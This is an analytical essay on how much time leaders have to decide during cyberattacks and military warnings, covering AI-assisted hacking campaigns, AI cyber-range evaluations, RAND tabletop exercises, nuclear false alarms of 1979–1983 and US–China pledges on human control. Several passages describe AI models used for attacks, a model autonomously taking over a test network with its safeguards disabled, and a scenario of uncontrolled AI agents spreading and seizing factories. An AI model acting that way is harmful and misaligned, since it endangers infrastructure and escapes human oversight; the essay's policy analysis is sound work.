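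Anthropic could use bans to hold off the attackers before it finished investigating, because each ban did the company almost no harm and could be reversed. There was a case for waiting, since banned attackers learn that someone has noticed them and may move to tools that nobody is watching. Anthropic's account leaves out who approved the bans and whether anyone argued for waiting. The announcement was less urgent than the bans because Anthropic had already notified the victims and authorities.

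Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used. Anthropic did not publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution to China. The figure of 80 to 90 percent also depends on how one counts the work.

### Three clocks

At least three clocks run during a serious cyberattack, and they start at different moments.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Usual length |
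|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder's | Someone breaks into a first computer | The intruder reaches the systems or data they wanted | Minutes to hours |
| The defenders' | Staff notice the intrusion | Staff shut the intruder out | Hours to days |
| The government's | Officials learn of the attack | They name the attacker and choose a response | Days to months |

Intruders are moving through computer networks faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer they entered to a second one. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike described the average as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

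Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals or locks the data. In *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, Kutscher (2026) reported that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell so far because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The pattern appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against fast attacks, so they have a reason to emphasize speed. But Kutscher did not credit AI with most of the change, and Mandiant still traced the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary failures by people and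 organizations.

Defenders can respond to an intrusion only after they notice it. Mandiant found that intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. If a chief executive learns of a spy after four months, it makes no difference that the spy reached a second computer in 29 minutes instead of 48.

Once defenders discover an intruder, they can contain it quickly. In December 2020, the US cybersecurity agency gave federal departments until noon the next day to disconnect network software made by SolarWinds, in which Russian spies had hidden a back door. Finding everything an intruder did takes longer, as in Anthropic's ten-day investigation.

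NotPetya is a good case for working out when a government's time to respond starts and ends, because the record of it is nearly complete. On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released a destructive program through an update to Ukrainian tax software. The program spread between computers without further instructions and scrambled their data. It looked like ransomware, which criminals use to lock data until the owner pays, but paying could not recover the data. Within hours it crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect its global network, too late to save most of it, and about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

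Governments took much longer to respond:

| Date | Time since the attack | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2017 | 4 days | Ukraine's security service blames Russia |
| February 15, 2018 | 233 days | Britain and the United States publicly blame Russia's military |
| March 15, 2018 | 261 days | The US Treasury announces sanctions |
| October 19, 2020 | More than 3 years | US prosecutors announce charges against six Russian officers |

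Officials identified the attacker sooner than these dates suggest. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had reached the same conclusion with high confidence by November 2017, three months before the public statement. Ukraine correctly blamed Russia within four days, but it was fighting Russian-backed forces at the time and might have done so whatever the evidence. The United States and Britain could wait months without much further harm, because the program had done most of its damage on the first day and sanctions could not undo it. The delay gave officials time to compare evidence and bring in allies, and several other governments backed the accusation within days of the announcement.

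### What the strongest models can do now

The figures for how fast intruders move come from attacks in 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the institute's earlier ranges, a small company network with weak defenses. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

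The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak route deliberately built in for a model to find, but Zero Energy had none. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported the times and costs.

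| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Neither of the successful models had human help. Both devised and tested their own ideas for getting in, and built or repaired tools as needed. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to last much longer.

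The test conditions favored the models in three ways. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which would hinder a member of the public using the released model, were switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A good security team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity, though detection usually takes 14 days.

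*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another tester, Irregular, found clearer limits in models' ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two Astra models, solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and the institute said its results supported the rating.

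Real AI-assisted attacks have begun to increase. In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC's head was still warning of a future rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the models' progress changes the risk for every organization.

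### Whether speed shortens the leader's window

The Zero Energy times can be used to estimate usable time. Suppose a company notices an intruder one hour after the break-in, needs two hours to disconnect its network safely, and loses nothing important until the intruder controls the whole network.

| Attack | Time to take over the network | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 hours | 39.6 hours |
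| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 hours | 12.4 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 hours | 2.3 hours |

A chief executive could consult the board and sleep on the decision during the slowest of these attacks, but would only have time to call the head of security, a lawyer and someone likely to disagree during the fastest. If the company took four hours to notice the fastest attack, it would have no usable time. Early detection therefore matters as much as the intruder's speed, and the company can improve it before an attack. Real defenders may have less time than this example suggests, since an intruder may steal something valuable long before controlling everything.

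Many of the urgent decisions are also too small for a chief executive. If an intruder will reach a second computer within half an hour, the first has to be isolated within minutes. A junior analyst can do that under a standing rule, or software can do it alone, and losing one employee's computer for a morning does little harm. Faster attacks make such pre-set responses more necessary, but they don't take these decisions away from the chief executive, who would never have made them anyway.

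The speed of a cyberattack hardly affects how long leaders have to decide on retaliation. If NotPetya had spread twice as fast, the White House would have had no less time to decide on sanctions. The exception is a counterattack meant to stop an ongoing attack, for example by disabling the computers that direct it. Leaders would have reason to hurry because such a counterattack becomes less valuable with every hour.

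A fast attack reduces the principal's own time to decide most when the only effective response is very disruptive and the attack keeps spreading. Disconnecting a national payment system or a large cloud provider, for example, would do too much damage for most governments to leave the decision to a junior official, but each hour of debate could leave more infected machines to clean. Governments can prepare by dividing such a shutdown into smaller ones, so that an official can cut off one data center immediately while ministers discuss the rest.

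Low cost could also reduce consultation by making it possible to launch many attacks at once. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts. A country under hundreds of simultaneous attacks might have many hours to decide about each, but the same few experts would have to advise on all of them.

Defenders could save time by giving more decisions to AI, but Martin reported that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. Chismon argued that attacking is mainly a technical problem. An attacker's program can fail with little consequence, while a defender's program that shuts down the wrong server may stop a hospital or factory. The people who run that server therefore want a say in such decisions, and their objections are often reasonable.

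### Two sets of exercises

No government has yet had to respond to a destructive attack by AI agents that nobody controls. The nearest evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which the research organization RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

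Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set one week later, after investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories.

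In the first turn, players in every group most wanted to know who had carried out the attack, because the best response to one attacker would rule out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they thought the United States would soon need China's help to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilize against China while asking for that help.

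Smith and colleagues also found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive steps that would themselves cause disruption. This is dangerous for a principal because fear of another attack makes delay seem riskier just when a mistake is most likely, since the attacker has not been identified.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised as a holding action, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Each group took less than two hours to separate these steps from the ones that depended on identifying the attacker.

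The exercise is weak evidence of how much time a real committee would have, because the researchers chose both time limits. They kept the sessions to two hours so that people could take part without preparing and RAND could repeat the exercise often. Rich Girven, writing about the wider project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. The researchers also scripted proof to arrive after a week, much sooner than the public attribution of NotPetya. A real committee would meet several times in such a week and give its staff questions to research between meetings. Some of the pressure the players felt came from the imposed deadline.

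*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the findings of three similar exercises that RAND's European branch ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and let anyone download it.

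The European players knew from the start that criminals were behind the attacks, so they argued instead about when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis. They hesitated to act against a company that the state had supported, and had to rely on that company's own assessment of its model. They also found that negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help. Officials could have agreed on a definition of a crisis months earlier, whereas investigators would have needed time to establish the fact that players lacked in the American exercise. Shamir and colleagues therefore listed agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis among the priorities for preparation.

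The release of the downloadable model in the second turn could also make attribution harder. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the attackers worked through its accounts, where it could see what they asked Claude to do. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on rented or stolen computers leaves no such record with the developer. Martin reported that the NCSC has already linked the recent rise in attacks partly to cheap, capable models of this kind. AI could thus speed up attacks while slowing the government's efforts to identify who is behind them.

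### Automatic retaliation and automatic shutdown

If people are too slow, a government could let software strike back. The prospect of certain and immediate retaliation may deter attackers, and the software could disable the attacking computers before they do more harm. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back without a person's approval. He objected that attackers often route their attacks through computers in other countries, so the program might hit an innocent party.

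A case from 1998 supports the objection. That February, intruders entered Pentagon computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. An automatic counterstrike could have hit the Emirates, and a president who had to decide quickly might have blamed Iraq.

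AI adds new ways for retaliation to fail or punish the wrong country. An attack might come from a model that nobody ordered to attack, and in the summer of 2026 models from four American companies reached real organizations' systems during security tests. A country that retaliated against such a model's home country could punish a government that had done nothing. The threat of retaliation also might not deter an AI acting alone, because no one knows whether it would value anything a government could threaten. An attacker who knew the rule for retaliation could forge evidence to start a fight between two other countries.

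Comparing the benefit of consulting advisers with the harm from delay also favors leaving retaliation to people. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could do more damage than the original attack, so advisers might prevent an enormous loss. Once an attack has stopped, waiting a week for evidence does little harm, so even a small chance that someone catches a false attribution justifies the delay. If attacks continue, delay does more harm, but disconnecting the targeted systems usually reduces that harm without hitting anyone abroad.

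An automatic shutdown is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing who attacked, and people can usually reverse it. It can still do harm. On the morning of May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and staff had shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline within little more than an hour. The attackers had hit the company's business computers, not the pipeline's controls. Colonial needed five days to restart the pipeline, and drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. The supervisor's decision was reasonable given what the company knew, since the attackers might have reached the controls next, but most of the public harm came from the shutdown.

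Automatic defenses can also fail without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. A shutdown rule that covers a whole country could do similar damage after a single false alarm, and an attacker might learn to trigger the shutdown.

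A government may not be able to carry out such a shutdown anyway. The players in RAND's American exercise doubted that the United States could switch off vulnerable systems on a large scale, or even knew which ones to switch off. In a small pilot study for *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 of the 65 powers and resources that they thought governments would need in an AI crisis, and judged that governments could rarely use them in time without preparation. They rated governments as better prepared for cyberattacks than for loss of control over an AI, because existing agencies could take on some of the work. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two people rating each item, and called the results illustrative. If they are right, a president could spend most of the usable time arranging the shutdown, even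 if nobody stopped to consult.

Security teams can isolate one computer on suspicion, because a mistake does little harm. Cutting off a data center calls for stronger evidence, a named official on duty and a plan for restoring service. A rule could also make larger shutdowns expire after a few hours unless ministers renew them, so that people who want to reconnect the system get a hearing the same day.

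## Warnings of military attack

After most cyberattacks, a government can take weeks to decide whether to retaliate, because waiting does little further harm. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles may have only minutes, because the missiles could destroy the weapons and communications needed to retaliate. The United States has declassified many of its records of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, which show minute by minute how people used the time.

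### From launch to impact

US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American warning system after two false alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. One American system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). These figures date from the Cold War, but ballistic missiles take about as long to cover the same distance today.

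The senators described the steps between a launch and a presidential decision:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch.
2. Radars detect the missiles themselves some minutes later. This is an independent check, because radars pick up a solid object instead of heat.
3. Duty officers at four command posts compare their data in a "missile display conference". The head of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, judges whether there is a threat.
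4. If there may be one, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
5. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president.

Duty officers dismissed nearly every alarm without going beyond a display conference. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

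Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Two figures give a rough idea of how the rest of the half hour would be spent: the time officers took to assess the November 1979 alarm, and a 1975 estimate, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them.

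| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile fired near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 25 to 30 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Officers assess the warning | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| American missiles get clear after the decision | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Left for reaching the president, briefing and deciding | 12 to 17 minutes | None |

Gates's figure is lower than 12 minutes, probably because someone has to find the president and explain the options, and because submarine-launched missiles could hit Washington before the land-based ones arrived. In three to seven minutes, a president would have time to hear an objection but not to have it investigated.

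At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, to tell him that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had actually picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

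### Why the president would have to hurry

How long a president has to respond to a missile attack depends on US policy as well as the missiles' flight time. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, a practice called launch on warning or launch under attack. To use that option, the president must decide before the warheads land, but the president can still retaliate afterward with whatever weapons survive.

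American officials argued for decades about whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send the order. But according to a witness, he also told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure enough survived.

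Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, supported having the option to launch on warning because it would make an attack on American missile silos riskier for the Soviet Union. Odom wanted to cancel it, arguing in 1979 that the warning systems were too unreliable and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Another critic in the Carter administration wrote that a president could decide within a few minutes but should not have to. President Reagan's policy was a compromise. It ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning, but aimed to keep Soviet planners unsure of what the United States would do.

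Brown's argument has some force, since a policy can deter an attacker without being carried out. But the deterrent requires forces that can launch within minutes, so a president who receives a false alarm would have only a few minutes to decide and could make an irreversible mistake. The deadline is therefore partly imposed by policy. George W. Bush questioned the practice as a candidate and Barack Obama did so as president, but neither ended it.

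Forces that can survive a first strike remove most of the pressure to decide quickly. Submarines at sea are the main example, because they are very hard to find. The president and the communications system must also survive, or nobody can give the order to retaliate. After the false alarms of June 1980, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged measures that would let the president choose when to respond, rather than having only the "five or ten minutes" that NORAD's warning allowed.

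Commanders can also protect bombers by sending them up on an uncertain warning, then recall them if it proves false. They cannot recall a ballistic missile, so a government study during the Eisenhower administration called it doubtful that the United States would fire one on a warning alone.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass launch orders to missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost. This took pressure off Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths. But the system was troubling because it left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker, acting on conditions that others had set in advance.

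### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed computer failures.

| | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| What displays showed | A mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles | 2 submarine missiles, then 200, then 2,020 land-based missiles |
| Cause | Test data in the live warning system | Probably a faulty 46-cent chip |
| When officers saw signs of an error | Within 1 minute | Within 2 to 3 minutes |
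| When the alarm ended | Under 6 minutes | After 32 minutes |
| What forces did | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started their engines, and a Pacific command aircraft took off |
| President's part | None | None |

In the first case, a simulated Soviet attack used for testing appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system sent it to other command posts. Officers there could also see data directly from the satellites and radars. Brown told Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Officers conferring on the warning dismissed it in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared. Four months later, NORAD's commander,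 Hartinger (1980), reported that its investigators couldn't reproduce the exact failure.

The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A failing part replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. According to the timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, alerted its crews in less than two minutes. The Pentagon's display began to show missiles twelve minutes after the first alarm, and soon showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

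*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that officers in the command posts recognized the data as false within two or three minutes, yet the alarm lasted longer than a missile's flight. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" after the officers had worked out that there was no attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew this. Calling the conference also started preparations to launch the Pacific command aircraft, which took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat. On June 6, NORAD ran the system the same way to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. Strategic Air Command then changed its pre-set response so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the crews.

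Carter learned of the June 3 alarm only after it was over. A note by his national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), shows that Carter read a fact sheet about it on the morning of June 5. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. during an alarm to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The hour and the number 2,200 fit June, but Gates's explanation, a misplaced exercise tape, fits November, so Gates may have merged the two incidents.

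The evidence from these cases is mixed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Brown was reassured in November, but by June he considered the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been tenser.

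A rough calculation supports Sagan's point about tension. Four threat assessment conferences in about 18 months is roughly one every 20 weeks, so the chance of a false alarm that serious was about 5 percent in any given week. If the chance of a real attack was 1 in 100,000 in a quiet week and 1 in 100 in a week of grave crisis, and a real attack would always cause an alarm, then the chance that an alarm was real was about 1 in 5,000 in the quiet week and 1 in 6 in the crisis.

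| | Chance of a false alarm that week | Chance of a real attack that week | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 5% | 0.001% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Week of grave crisis | 5% | 1% | About 1 in 6 |

The chances of attack are invented, but they show why the same display could be easy to dismiss one week and terrifying the next. In the second case, a quick look at the raw sensor data would be the most useful thing a president could do with the time.

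That check works only if the sensors are right. On March 14, 1980, satellites correctly detected Soviet missiles rising from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, after officers waited and learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

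On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported one American missile and then four more because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed any. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him with preventing a retaliatory launch. That may be too strong, since his superiors could also have doubted the warning. But they would have had less time, and Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike.

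### The Gulf of Tonkin

The missile alarms left little time to decide, but President Johnson had plenty on August 4, 1964, and still ordered an attack within hours. Two days earlier, North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of August 4, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. It was morning in Washington, and by lunchtime Johnson and his advisers had decided to strike back.

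Early that afternoon, Washington received a message from Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, saying that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes now appeared doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He was well placed to challenge the plan, because he had been there and had no reason to play down an attack on his own ships.

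McNamara telephoned Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, about the doubts. Sharp, who had already recommended air strikes, sought confirmation from the ships. Herrick replied that he was sure the original ambush was genuine but still doubted much of what followed. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs then reviewed the evidence, and the order to strike went out a little after 5 p.m., about four hours after Herrick's warning. Johnson announced the strikes on television shortly before midnight. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two American planes, killing one pilot. On August 7, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Johnson used as authority to expand the war.

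Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later studied the messages that officials had taken as proof of a second attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, he concluded that no second attack took place. One intercept that seemed to describe preparations for an attack was actually about recovering boats damaged on August 2. He also found that the way the agency presented its intelligence kept the administration from getting a complete and objective account. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts*, he believed analysts had made the intercepts "fit the claim" of an attack.

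An NSA official answered Hanyok in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), agreeing that he had strengthened the case against a second attack but disputing other parts of his account. Paters, a retired naval officer, puts more of the blame on senior officials, who he thinks distorted the facts and deceived the public. If Hanyok is right, Johnson could have consulted more people that afternoon and still heard the same mistaken answer, because they would all have relied on the same faulty intelligence. A day's delay would have helped only if someone had used it to reread the original intercepts and question the crews.

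Waiting a day would have done little harm. The destroyers were undamaged and could have moved out to sea, where aircraft carriers could protect them. North Vietnam might have dispersed its boats or prepared its air defenses, but it could have done much the same after a prompt strike. The pressure to respond quickly was mainly political. Reports of the fight were already reaching the press, and Johnson faced an election in three months against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness. Johnson wanted to announce his response that evening, but he had set that deadline himself and could have moved it.

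The benefit of waiting is harder to estimate. Officials had drafted a congressional resolution and chosen bombing targets months earlier, so Johnson might have found another occasion to use them. Even so, a review was clearly worth a one-day delay, because it had a fair chance of preventing an unjustified strike and a congressional vote based on an attack that never happened.

### How AI could shorten or lengthen the window

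AI could make leaders feel more rushed, even though it will not make ballistic missiles fly much faster. Leaders can wait before retaliating if their submarines and mobile launchers would survive a first strike. If AI could locate these forces using large amounts of sensor data, a government might fear losing them and return to relying on a quick launch. Seawater still hides submarines well, so AI may not be able to find them soon, but a leader who merely suspected that a rival could do so would feel the same pressure.

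On the battlefield, AI is already reducing the time for human review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval officer whose AI system identifies a hostile boat with 94 percent confidence. She has time to read the score but not to consider what might be wrong with it. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a system's recommendation and a lethal strike. It bases this partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The drivers understood almost nothing of their surroundings in the first three seconds and learned little more after seven. The rule would not apply to defenses against incoming rockets and shells, which leave no time for review, and commanders could waive it.

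The group concedes that the delay could put American forces at a disadvantage against an enemy without one. It points out that in 2003, the operator of an American Patriot battery had less than ten seconds before the battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and that a five-second minimum would not have fixed that problem. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but hardly enough to consult anyone. A president would decide whether to adopt the rule, which advisers can debate for months, and would not approve such strikes one by one.

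AI could give leaders more time by checking warnings faster. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping people in control. Officers took up to six minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979, so a system that did the same work in one minute could give the president up to five more. That would roughly double the time available on Gates's estimate, but still leave too little for a full discussion.

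Whether AI would also cause more false alarms depends on how militaries connect it to their warning systems. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors because the computer's messages did not match the raw sensor data. If one AI model combined all the data into a single assessment, officers might never see such a mismatch. Developers would have no real examples of a mass nuclear attack, so they would have to train the model on exercises and simulations, the kind of data that caused the alarm of November 1979. A separate model that looked only for faults would be safer, because its mistakes would not remove any of the other evidence available to officers.

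Warning leaders earlier could give them far more time than checking warnings faster. An AI system that detected preparations for an attack three days ahead would leave time for diplomacy and moving forces out of danger. But preparations are easier to misread than launches. In the early 1980s, the Soviet KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength, and its results added to Soviet leaders' fear of a first strike. A government that receives constant warnings about a rival's intentions may put its own forces on alert, and the rival's AI may then flag those movements as preparations for war.

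People may also be slower to interpret a crisis in which the other side uses AI. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise about an imagined Taiwan blockade, experts could not tell whether a person or an AI was behind China's moves, which made China's intentions harder to judge. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought this would lengthen deliberation, but that a fake video, such as one of Taiwan's president under arrest, could meanwhile increase public pressure to act. They also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when it involved an AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only a human operator. Leaders might therefore need longer to understand a crisis while facing more public pressure to act.

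The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in 2025 that AI in conventional forces could raise the risk of nuclear escalation even if nobody connected it to nuclear weapons. The institute and Cotton may both be right. Faster analysis gives a leader more time if nothing else changes, but commanders may use the saved minutes to act sooner, and a rival who expects this will hurry too.

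### What the United States and China have said

American and Chinese leaders have repeatedly endorsed human control of military decisions, though in different words and with different scope.

| Date | Statement | Applies to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States will keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions | American nuclear weapons | Published US policy |
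| January 2023 | People must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | American autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both countries' nuclear weapons | Each government's summary of the meeting |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Both countries' forces | An American official's spoken account |

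After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television their understanding about military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule for major operations would leave out most of the battlefield strikes in which people now have seconds to review an AI's advice. China described the understanding more broadly and vaguely, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026.

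Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Without a definition of "involved", either side could satisfy the agreement with an officer who approves whatever the system recommends. Even with a definition, verification would be hard because an outside inspector can't easily tell whether someone reviewed a strike or merely pressed a button.

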